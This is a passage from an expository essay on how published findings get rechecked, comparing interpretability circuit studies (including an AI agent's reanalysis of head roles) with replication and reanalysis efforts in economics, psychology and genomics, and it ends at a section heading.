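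In this study, the published indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.00% of new prompts. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes, because those mistakes are rare.

### An agent that worked out the roles again

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent would assign components the same roles as six published analyses had.

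| Task | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18 heads (without the backups) | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward blocks | 2 |
| Acronyms: "Chief Executive Officer" gives "CE", then "O" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects: naming the colour of one item in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
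| Entity tracking: recalling which object is in Box F | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it received 20 prompts, along with tools for seeing where an attention head attends, converting a component's output into scores for words, and patching activations. It proposed several explanations at a time and designed experiments to choose between them, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched.

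The agent agreed with the published roles fairly often, but seldom on all of them. Overall, it did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The disagreements are more informative because Haklay and colleagues investigated two of them with their own measurements.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples from a large collection of general text. The label came from work on indirect-object sentences and might fit better there, although the agent did not find the pattern consistently in those sentences either. Most readers would also expect a "previous-token head" to attend to the previous token in ordinary text.

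The other case concerned 40 of the 64 heads in the entity-tracking circuit. The original paper called them value fetchers, heads that attend to the object in the correct box and copy it to the output. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the 500 examples tested. Head 14.13 did so in 2% of them. When the team converted the heads' outputs into word scores, five heads favoured a wrong object in more than half of the examples.

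A third test gave the label more support. The team replaced each head's output with its output from a different prompt, which should seldom help if the head supports the right answer. For every head, the replacement raised the probability of the right answer by 1% or more in at most 18% of cases. The heads as a group may therefore do roughly what the original paper described, even though the description is wrong for many of them individually. Nikhil Prakash worked on both papers, so the reanalysis was partly a researcher rechecking his own labels.

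### What the agent may have remembered

The cases where the agent agreed with the published analysis are weak confirmation, because the agent may have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed groups of heads and their roles with only a few mistakes. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its earlier analysis. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one from a single example.

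The team tested how far the agent relied on its experiments by mixing scrambled results into the real ones for the indirect-object task. Accuracy fell substantially only when scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. An agent working purely from memory would not have been affected, so this one was using the evidence. It is less clear why accuracy did not fall much at lower percentages. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been detectable.

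Memorization can't easily explain the agent's disagreements with the published answers, since an agent reciting those answers would have agreed with them. The agent's doubts about the two labels are therefore better supported than its many matches, and anyone can repeat the measurements behind those doubts without an agent.

The team also tried a check that doesn't use the published descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For five of the six analyses, they scored each grouping from −1 to 1 according to whether heads were more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published groupings scored between 0.02 (for coloured objects) and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The human researchers had evidently found real similarities, but a much better grouping may be possible for coloured objects.

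### Audits of papers and claims

Some audits involve no new experiments and only examine what researchers reported. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway through the model.

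In the team's first audit, one person coded ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on the assumptions needed to support causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating these assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two papers mainly criticised existing methods.

Two coders reviewed 30 papers for the second audit, and neither found a dedicated section in any of them. However, they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text had such a section. They judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the team settled disagreements. Agreement on this question was modest (Cohen's kappa = 0.43).

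Lin and Liu make a reasonable case for stating assumptions, but they measured only whether papers state them, and a paper that doesn't can still be right. They also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads in GPT-2 small, but the published circuit has 26. They cite Makelov and colleagues as an example of a later correction, but that work questioned a method that Wang and colleagues had not used to find their circuit.

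Mechanistic Validity, a website whose home page and case studies carry no author's name, grades individual claims. Its *Verdicts* page defines five levels:

1. Proposed: the claim is testable, but nobody has shown a causal effect.
2. Causally suggestive: disabling the mechanism changes the behaviour.
3. Mechanistically supported: the mechanism is also sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
4. Triangulated: methods with different weaknesses agree.
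5. Validated: the account is complete within a stated scope.

A claim can also be graded as underdetermined, if several explanations fit equally well, or as disconfirmed. Each claim gets the grade that its weakest kind of evidence supports, so excellent experiments cannot make up for an unreliable measurement.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* rates two of its 13 claims as validated, both about toy models, and one, about induction heads, as triangulated. It rates seven as causally suggestive, including the circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than, and three as only proposed. It rates none as disconfirmed.

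The most useful entry may be the one on the Python documentation circuit. Suppose a function takes the parameters "size", "colour" and "price", and its documentation has described the first two. The model should name "price" next. It might do this by tracking which variable belongs where, or by copying the third name into the third slot. Mechanistic Validity points out that the published tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

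The grades need checking. The list of case studies puts greater-than and copy suppression at level 2, but the page that defines the levels gives both as examples of level 3. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study: IOI Circuit* describes comparison with other models as untested, although Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had published an analysis of the indirect-object task in Pythia in 2024. A low grade also means only that evidence is missing, not that a later study changed the claim.

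### Known cases

The table below combines these tests with those in earlier sections. It lists known cases, not a sample of published circuits.

| Circuit | Model | Release | Later tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Weights and code public | Many, over four years | Refined, narrowed and partly reinterpreted |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | Weights and checkpoints public | Haklay and colleagues tested head 2.6 on general text | One label questioned |
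| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Weights public | Failed all three tests by Shi and colleagues | Exact boundary doubtful; no new explanation |
| Python documentation | Four-layer model with attention heads only | Weights public | Passed one of the three tests | Unresolved between two explanations |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Weights public | Comparison with altered circuits by Geng and colleagues; agent's analysis | No known revision |
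| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | Weights public | Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between unrelated tasks | Circuit unrevised; claim of an algorithm shared with indirect objects weakened |
| Entity tracking | Llama 7B | Weights released for research | Three tests of 40 heads | One group label questioned |
| Induction heads | Many, from two layers up | First models private, later ones public | Passed two of the three tests; found throughout the Pythia family | Confirmed |
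| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small | Weights public | Searches in Pythia | Confirmed, though in Pythia the heads can help the task instead of hurting it |

None of the nine findings has been overturned, but this may be because circuits that were refuted early never became well known enough to be listed. The rows also overlap, since copy suppression is both a separate finding and a reinterpretation of two heads in the first row.

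A later study that uses a published circuit does not always test it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used the greater-than task to evaluate cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small because the task's circuit was already well understood. In a study like that, agreement supports both the tool and the circuit, but researchers will tend to blame a mismatch on the tool.

### Why there is no reliable rate

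It is tempting to take the six analyses that Haklay and colleagues examined, note that they questioned labels in two, and report that a third of circuit findings have problems. Even if the six were a random sample, the uncertainty would be huge. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from few cases, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

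where $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 2 out of 6, this becomes (0.653 ± 0.495) / 1.640, or about 10% to 70%. Finding problems in 20 out of 60 would narrow the range to between 23% and 46%.

The six analyses were not a random sample, because the team needed papers that described the role of every component. Four of the six are about models in the GPT-2 family, and two are about the same task. The rate of problems also depends on the unit counted, since the same two problems affect two of the six analyses (33%) but only two of the 25 labelled groups they contain (8%).

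Revision counts give a distorted picture of how many published circuits are flawed, because researchers retest famous circuits far more than obscure ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 published circuits, every circuit has a flaw that a careful test has a 30% chance of finding. Ten famous circuits receive five tests each, 30 others receive one, and the remaining 60 receive none. About eight of the famous circuits will be revised (1 − 0.7^5 is 83%), along with nine of the others. The revision rate is then 83% for famous circuits, 43% for all tested circuits and 17% for all published circuits, although all 100 have a flaw.

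Someone who reruns a circuit analysis in an afternoon and finds that it works has little to write a paper about. If most confirmations go unpublished, published retests will make circuit findings look less reliable than they are. Some failures also go unpublished, particularly when a newcomer gets a different answer from a well-known paper and assumes the mistake is their own.

Many revisions are also not labeled as revisions. McDougall and colleagues rightly presented copy suppression as a discovery about head 10.7, and the 2022 paper that had tentatively suggested a different purpose for the head did not need a correction. A search for retractions, errata or papers with "replication" in the title would miss this case. To count such cases, someone has to read each later paper and decide whether it changes an earlier claim or only adds to it.

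These biases don't predictably cancel, so collecting more known cases won't show how often findings are revised. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to sample published analyses at random and list the claims in each. They would also need to choose the tests and define what counts as a revision in advance. If about a third of the analyses needed revising, a sample of roughly 85 would be enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, provided that the testers published every result, including confirmations.

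## Reanalysis in economics and psychology

Nobody seems to have retested a random sample of interpretability papers, but social scientists have sampled and retested papers in their own fields. In the largest project, SCORE, 865 researchers assessed claims from papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it, and the main results appeared in April 2026. In the 1980s, economists were already counting how many of their papers they could reproduce, and one of their leading journals has required authors to share data since 2005.

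Economists mostly pushed for the release of data and code so that others could rerun an analysis, while psychologists are better known for repeating experiments on new people. Economists have done a great deal about access to the material, the first of the four steps to a correction. As far as anyone can measure, they have done very little about the last step, getting readers to take notice.

### Getting the files

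Dewald, Thursby and Anderson (1986), in *Replication in Empirical Economics*, described a two-year project in which they collected programs and data from authors in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* and tried to reproduce the published results. They concluded that inadvertent errors were common. Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, put the project's success rate at 7 of 54 papers, or 13%, counting only papers for which the project team had the files, the right software and the authors' help.

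The archive alone did not solve the problem. In 2006, another team examined the same journal's archive and found data and code for only 62 of the 186 papers it could otherwise have checked. It reproduced the results of 14.

Two researchers tried to reproduce the articles in a single issue of the *American Economic Review* and succeeded with only one of them. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, then the journal's editor, responded by requiring authors to submit data and code. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, made data sharing mandatory in 2005, and several other top journals adopted similar rules.

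Chang and Li tested how well such rules worked. They took 67 macroeconomics papers published in 13 journals between 2008 and 2013 and tried to reproduce each paper's main result from its authors' files. Excluding six papers that relied on confidential data, they obtained files for 29 of 35 papers in journals that required them and 11 of 26 in journals that didn't. They reproduced 59% of the papers under a sharing rule and 21% of the others.

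Overall, they reproduced 22 of the 67 papers (33%) without contacting the authors. With the authors' help, and excluding eight papers that used confidential data or software they did not own, they reproduced 29 of 59 (49%). Most of the failures were due to missing files, since 21 of the 30 papers they could not reproduce had no complete set to run. When they had the files, they reproduced 29 of 38 papers (76%).

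Their standard was deliberately lenient. If a paper estimated that each extra dollar of government spending raises GDP by 2 dollars, any result above 1 dollar counted as a success. Part of the rise from 13% in 1986 to 76% may therefore come from the definition, and part from the choice of journals. (Chang and Li also made a filing error of their own. They recorded one paper as lacking files and later realised that its author had sent them a complete archive.)

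Six of the 35 papers that came under a sharing rule still had no usable files, because editors did not strictly enforce it. In 2018 the American Economic Association appointed a data editor to enforce the rule. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) reports that the data editor checks that the data and code for every accepted paper are complete and that the code produces the published results. The timing probably matters as much as the check, because an author waiting for a paper to appear has a strong reason to find a missing file, and much less reason when a stranger asks for it five years later.

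### A rerun can reproduce a mistake

The Institute for Replication organises checks of economics and political science papers on a large scale. As Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, its reviewers examine the files that come with a paper, run the code step by step, discuss problems with the original authors and write a report. In 2024 it released results for 110 papers from leading journals. Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024) quotes the main figures:

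| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code on their data | Over 85% of papers fully reproducible |
| Reading the code for errors, apart from minor ones such as missing packages | Errors in about 25% of papers |
| Changing the analysis, in 5,511 variations | About 70% robust |

The first two rows can both be true because a rerun repeats the original mistakes. A script that accidentally drops the last year of data will do so on anyone's computer and produce exactly the published number. Even if every paper that failed the rerun also contained a coding error, that would account for at most 15% of papers, so at least another 10% must have reproduced perfectly with an error in the code.

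The data editor's check has the same limit. Ankel-Peters and colleagues doubt it would have caught the deeper coding errors that critics later found in *American Economic Review* papers. So economists have become much better at catching incomplete or broken files, but only somewhat better at catching a wrong analysis in files that run. Similarly, rerunning the 2022 code for the indirect-object circuit would not have shown how much the circuit's score depends on the settings.

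The 70% figure covers the changes that reviewers thought to try. It comes from a more demanding check than the 85% figure, but a paper with a poor research design can pass both.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's 90% threshold

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries grow much more slowly once public debt passes 90% of GDP. They sorted data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 by level of debt. Growth averaged 4.1% a year where debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% between 30% and 90%, and −0.1% above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending relied on this result. In his 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

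Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result. They had put their historical data on a website but hadn't said exactly which series, years and methods they had used. Herndon's teachers doubted him at first, and one of them, Robert Pollin, recalls in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) that he assumed the student had to be wrong. Herndon then asked the two economists for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it.

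With the spreadsheet, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could trace where the number came from. They calculated that average growth above the 90% threshold was 2.2%, not −0.1%, and attributed the difference to three problems:

- Missing years: the calculation left out early post-war years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had debt above 90%. New Zealand's growth in its four missing years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%, an average of about 5.1%. The United States stayed in for the same period, although its economy was shrinking in three of those four years.
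- A coding error in the spreadsheet.
- Weighting: the calculation averaged each country's growth first and then counted all countries equally, however many years each had spent above the threshold.

The weighting can matter a great deal. Suppose one country spends one year above 90% and shrinks by 8%, while another spends 20 years there and grows by 2% a year. Averaging the two countries gives −3%, and averaging all 21 years gives about +1.5%. Neither method is absurd, but a reader needs to know which one produced the figure.

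The spreadsheet error became famous, and the World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% to it alone. But Herndon and colleagues found that the three problems magnified one another. The other two were choices by the analysts, which someone might have defended if the paper had described them.

Their correction overturned the claim that growth drops sharply at 90%. It did not show that debt is harmless, and for the purpose of the exercise they kept the original assumption that debt affects growth and not the reverse. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged some of the mistakes in published errata and stood by other parts of their work.

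The error in "Growth in a Time of Debt" stood for about three years, although the historical data were public. Herndon and his teachers received the spreadsheet on 4 April 2013 and posted their critique 11 days later. An interpretability researcher who has a model's public weights but not the analysis code is in much the same position as Herndon was before he had the spreadsheet.

### Comments that few people cite

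The Reinhart–Rogoff correction started a worldwide debate, which is very unusual. Ankel-Peters and colleagues studied what normally happens, using the comments that the *American Economic Review* publishes on its own papers. Most of these challenge the original. The journal published 56 of them between 2010 and 2020, on 53 papers, and the original authors replied to 37. (Herndon and colleagues published elsewhere, so their critique is not among them.)

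Serious comments did not visibly reduce citations of the original papers, nor were they regularly cited alongside them, as we would expect if economists corrected themselves. After the comments came out, the original papers averaged 74 citations a year and the comments 7. Even in three prestigious journals, including the *American Economic Review* itself, only 41 of 205 references to the originals also mentioned the comment.

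Some comments confirm the original or criticise only a detail, and nobody is obliged to cite those. The team therefore rated how important each comment was and asked authors on both sides to do the same. The pattern also held for the comments they thought other economists should cite.

The team judged the decline from graphs, without a statistical test, and had only a few dozen cases. However, Coupé and Reed had compared citations after 204 replications in economics with those of similar papers that nobody had replicated, and found no penalty either.

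Citations are a crude measure of belief, though. An economist might cite a paper for its data, or as an example of a disputed claim. The survey also showed that the original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution still stood, so someone who still cites it is not necessarily ignoring a settled conclusion. But a reader who finds the original without the comment cannot tell that it is disputed. On this evidence, the last step of correction has hardly improved in economics.

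Publishing a correction may have become harder. Comments made up more than 10% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* in the 1980s, but only 2–3% in recent years. This drop overstates the decline in checking, because most of the early comments were about theory. But the journal now publishes far more papers based on data, and comments on data have not increased in proportion.

The team asked every editor since 1985 about this. Orley Ashenfelter believed that comments do not earn the same "points" as other papers when universities decide on tenure. Robert Moffitt said that a negative comment brings months of argument with the original authors, and suspected that many people would rather write a new paper criticising the old one. Comment writers were also, on average, less senior than the people they criticised. Organised projects such as the Institute for Replication avoid some of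 these problems, because no junior researcher has to handle a dispute alone.

### Psychology and new participants

In the early 2010s the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues, working as the Open Science Collaboration, repeated the studies in 100 psychology papers using new data. They matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). This was replication, not reanalysis, because they did not reuse the original data.

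SCORE used the same approach across the social sciences. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, reported on replications of 164 papers, some with new participants and some with existing data that the original authors had not used. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original:

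| Field | Papers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, including health | 58 | 49.0% |
| Economics, including finance | 24 | 42.5% |
| All six fields | 164 | 49.3% |

The rise in psychology from 39% to 49% is not good evidence of improvement. With 58 papers, the uncertainty is roughly 13 percentage points in either direction, and the projects chose their papers differently. The results also don't show that economists' stricter data policies raise the replication rate, although 24 papers are too few to rule out an effect. There is no strong reason to expect one, because sharing data lets others find mistakes in an analysis but doesn't fix small samples or chance results.

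The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues measured them as correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and found a median of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is inevitable when journals prefer significant results. With 100 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.10, any study of that size that finds a significant effect in the right direction must report at least about twice the true value.

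A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong. The teams planned samples that would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size, but the true effects may be smaller. A sample of 545, the median for the replications, would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions of a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition.

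Circumstances can also change between the original study and its repetition. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test people's political behaviour. A team repeating it years later has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, that country's leader. Any of these choices might be reasonable, but if the result differs, the original researchers can say that the new study tested something else.

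### What happens when authors share data

Reanalysis avoids that argument, because psychologists can go back to the original data if the authors kept and shared them. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 SCORE papers. They searched the papers, online archives and authors' websites, then wrote to the corresponding authors. They obtained data for 24% of the papers. The share was 54% in political science, 39% in economics and 14.5% in the other four fields combined, including psychology. Even counting datasets it could rebuild from public sources, the team had material for only 41 of 146 psychology and health papers.

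They then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers from all six fields. As the Center for Open Science reports, they matched 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, which usually meant within 15% of the original figures. The rates depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

| Material | Precise match | At least approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code from the authors | 77% | 91% |
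| Dataset rebuilt from public sources | 11% | 38% |

A mismatch on a rebuilt dataset may be only weak evidence against the original result. Authors make many small decisions between the raw data and the final table, such as which incomplete answers to discard, and they seldom report all of them. Whoever rebuilds the dataset can also make mistakes.

The 74% success rate covers only the papers that somebody could check. The successes make up about 17.5% of all 600 papers. This lower figure measures how much of the literature an outsider can verify at present, and it would rise quickly if more authors shared their files. It does not mean that the other 82.5% of papers are wrong.

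Miske and colleagues found data for 87.5% of papers in journals that required data sharing, compared with 16% in journals with no policy on data, code or checks. Papers in journals with a policy were also more likely to reproduce precisely (65–72%, compared with 40% in journals without one). This comparison was exploratory, and journals may adopt such a policy because researchers in their field already share. Still, the gap in data availability is so large that the rules probably have some effect.

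In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals in the sample required data, required code or checked results before publication, compared with 7% of journals in the other fields, including psychology. By mid-2025, the figures were 94% and 43%. Only 12 of the 62 journals check results before publication, up from two in 2018. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, points out that many of the strongest requirements came after SCORE's sample ended, so its figures probably understate what authors share today.

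### Several analysts and one dataset

A shared dataset also lets researchers find out how much a result depends on who analysed it. In a many-analyst study, several teams independently use the same data to answer the same question. Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors did this for SCORE in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each study's data to at least five analysts. Other researchers assessed whether each reanalysis was statistically appropriate.

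They measured effects in standard deviations and counted a result as the same if it fell within 0.05 of the original. If the original effect was 0.40, for example, anything from 0.35 to 0.45 counted. By that standard, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result. With a range four times as wide, from 0.20 to 0.60 in the example, 57% did.

The conclusions varied less than the numerical results. In 74% of reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. In 24%, the analyst found no effect or could not tell, and in only 2% did the analyst find the opposite effect. Most disagreements were therefore about the strength of the evidence rather than the direction of the effect.

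A multiverse analysis such as Mahale's study of circuits gives equal weight to every combination of settings, some of which might appeal to almost nobody. In a many-analyst study, independent analysts make the choices that people in the field really make, including ones that the organisers would not have listed. But five analysts cannot explore many options, and if they all trained in the same tradition, they may share a bad habit. Interpretability researchers could run such a study on a released model more cheaply than most other researchers could run one.

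### Uneven progress in psychology

Psychologists have become better at finding and publishing failed replications mainly by organising large projects. An individual who fails to repeat a famous experiment has to persuade a journal that the failure is interesting, and may give up. SCORE's replicators had their designs reviewed before they collected data, and the project reported successes and failures together. Still, teams completed replication attempts for only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, partly because some studies would have cost too much or taken too long to repeat.

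It is harder to say whether readers have improved. The citation figures from the *American Economic Review* come from one journal in another field and may not hold for psychology. SCORE offers a hint that informed readers are less credulous than citation counts might suggest. Two groups of people predicted which findings would replicate, and their best forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time. None of the three automated systems that SCORE tested was consistently effective. Researchers apparently have useful doubts about published findings before anyone repeats the study, but a newcomer would not find those doubts in the papers.

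Another SCORE team compared the different kinds of check across the whole project and found that passing one was only weakly related to passing the others. A paper whose code reruns perfectly is not much more likely to replicate, and a result that holds up with new participants can still depend on a faulty questionnaire that both studies used. A journal that checks code before publication therefore addresses only one source of error.

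## Reanalysis in genomics

Genomics, the study of an organism's whole DNA and the activity of its genes, resembles interpretability more closely than economics or psychology does. Researchers share very large datasets in public repositories and analyse them with long chains of software, so someone who doubts a claim about tumours can often download the original files and rerun every step. The results are also hard to judge by eye. A doctor may know from experience that a high value on one blood test is a bad sign, but nobody has such intuitions about a score calculated from 50 genes. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, point out that people have to trust that the code behind such a score is right.

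### Early release and compulsory deposit

In February 1996, funders and scientists from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, met in Bermuda. They agreed that large sequencing centres funded for the public good should make all their human sequence freely available. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, they wanted to encourage research and stop the centres from gaining a privileged position. Under the agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, centres were to release sequence "as soon as possible", and some planned to do so daily.

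The well-known 24-hour deadline dates from April 1997, when NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, called on the large sequencing projects it funded to release any assembled stretch of 2,000 or more DNA letters within that time. Its 1991 policy had allowed six months. In December 2000, NHGRI added weekly release of the sequencing machines' raw output (NHGRI, 2003).

At a second Bermuda meeting in 1997, the participants set an error limit of one wrong letter in 10,000 for most sequence. They also endorsed a trial in which centres would exchange raw data, reassemble each other's sequences and look for discrepancies. Two centres would receive the same data, in the hope of creating "competition to detect errors".

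Gene activity data are harder to share than DNA sequences because they are hard to interpret without a record of which tissue they came from and how the laboratory treated it. In the 2000s biologists mostly measured gene activity with microarrays, chips that record the activity of thousands of genes at once. *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues, 2001) proposed a standard for what researchers should report so that others could verify their results. The standard covers the raw data, the processed data, a description of each sample and the design of the experiment. Several journals then required researchers to deposit their data in a public repository.

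In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009) describe how two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006.

| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in principle | 2 |
| Reproduced partly, or with some discrepancies | 6 |
| Not reproduced | 10 |

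The main obstacle was missing data, although Baggerly and Coombes note that the journal required authors to deposit all raw data at the time. Most of the discrepancies arose because authors had not fully described their data or how they processed them. Economists also encountered missing data when editors did not enforce data-sharing rules. But even perfect enforcement would not have filled the gaps in the descriptions, because these journals did not yet require the analysis code.

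### The Duke cancer-drug predictors

In late 2006 Potti, Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would help a patient. They started with public data on how a standard panel of cancer cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely) responded to each drug. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours.

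Baggerly and Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, examined the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. The raw data were public but the processing was poorly documented, so they had to work out from the published results what the Duke team must have done, an approach they called forensic bioinformatics.

Their work on the drug cisplatin shows how it went. The Duke team had published a list of 45 gene measurements and a heatmap, a coloured grid of each gene's activity in each cell line, but had not named the lines. Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the analysis in four steps:

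1. They plotted the listed genes across all 30 candidate cell lines. The genes did not separate sensitive lines from resistant ones.
2. They moved every gene down by one row in the data table, because they had seen that mistake in the team's earlier gene lists. Now the lines separated clearly.
3. They guessed which lines the team had used and ran the team's own software on them. By changing one line at a time and keeping the best change, they raised the number of matching genes from 30 to 41.
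4. The software now reproduced the published heatmap exactly.

The published list therefore named the wrong genes. All but four were one row away from the right ones. The software never produced the other four, which included ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA-repair genes that the Duke team had singled out as making the result biologically plausible. Two of the four were not on the chip that supplied the data.

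The data for doxorubicin had worse problems. The Duke team had tested its predictor on 122 samples and counted 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant, but the public datasets it cited contained 94 sensitive and 28 resistant samples. The counts were nearly reversed, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. In a file the team posted later, only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. After a formal correction, the team listed 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six had both labels.

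The labels for pemetrexed were also reversed. Doctors in a clinical trial were already using the predictors to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin for lung cancer patients. If the method worked at all, reversed labels could lead doctors to give patients the wrong drug. Baggerly and Coombes didn't think it worked, because their own predictions, made without the errors, were no better than chance.

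Baggerly and Coombes found the errors quickly, but correcting them took years, according to the timeline in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology* (Baggerly, 2025). The two statisticians sent their first questions on 8 November 2006 and their first report of errors on 21 November. The Duke team stood by its method, and trials began in 2007. Duke suspended the trials in autumn 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes published their reconstruction. That November, the two statisticians reported errors in all 59 samples in newly posted validation data. Of these, 43 had the wrong sample label and the other 16 had mislabelled genes.

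Duke nevertheless announced in January 2010 that its investigation had strengthened its confidence in the approach, and reopened the trials. Baggerly obtained the investigators' report through a freedom of information request and found no mention of the November findings. Duke suspended the trials again in July and ended them in November 2010, after enrolling 117 patients. When a journal retracted one of the papers that autumn, Baggerly and Coombes wrote in The Cancer Letter that they had reported "the exact problems now cited" a year earlier. The original 2006 paper had been retracted by January 2011. Duke cited mislabelled patient responses in the validation data, in an explanation quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Journal retracts paper based on withdrawn work* (2011).

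In 2015 a federal investigation ended in what Baggerly describes as an official finding of fraud. He calls the case pathological, but adds that the most common mistakes in such work are simple, like shifted rows and swapped labels. The reanalysis could show that the numbers were wrong, but not whether anyone had falsified them.

### Mouse and human tissues

In 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, compared gene activity in mice and humans. Earlier studies had found that gene activity in a mouse's liver is more like that in a human liver than that in the mouse's other organs. The consortium reported that samples grouped mainly by species rather than by organ. This would have been a serious problem for medicine, which relies on mice to stand in for people.

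Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, obtained the names of the sequence files from the original team in December 2014 and downloaded the files. Each sequence fragment in the files has an identifier that records the machine, the run and the position on the machine. They used these identifiers to work out that the laboratory had sequenced the 26 samples (13 tissues each from humans and mice) in five batches. Two batches contained only human samples, two only mouse samples, and one both.

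Batches usually differ slightly for technical reasons. When each species has its own batch, those differences look exactly like differences between species:

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{species effect} + \text{batch effect}$$

Suppose a gene's measured expression is 10 in human liver and 7 in mouse liver. The species effect could be 3 and the batch effect 0, or the other way round, and it is impossible to determine which from those two numbers alone.

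Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the grouping by species. After they applied a standard batch correction, the samples grouped mostly by tissue. Rafael Irizarry, a statistician who reviewed their paper, objected that the correction was bound to produce this result, because removing the batch effect also removes most of any real species effect. Gilad agreed. In the paper, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong", because the study's design made it impossible to settle the question.

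The original authors responded by sequencing their samples again with the species mixed across batches, and the samples still grouped by species. This is a good answer to the criticism about sequencing, but it can't settle whether species differences caused the grouping, because the human and mouse tissues had also been collected and prepared differently before sequencing, and most came from males in one species and females in the other. Gilad argued that the consortium was responsible for ruling out these explanations.

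The criticism first appeared in public as a tweet on 28 April 2015. In *Mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, the blogger rmflight was annoyed that the tweet did not explain the methods, which followed in the paper three weeks later. This complaint will be familiar to interpretability researchers, who often post criticisms on forums and social media.

### Microbes in tumours

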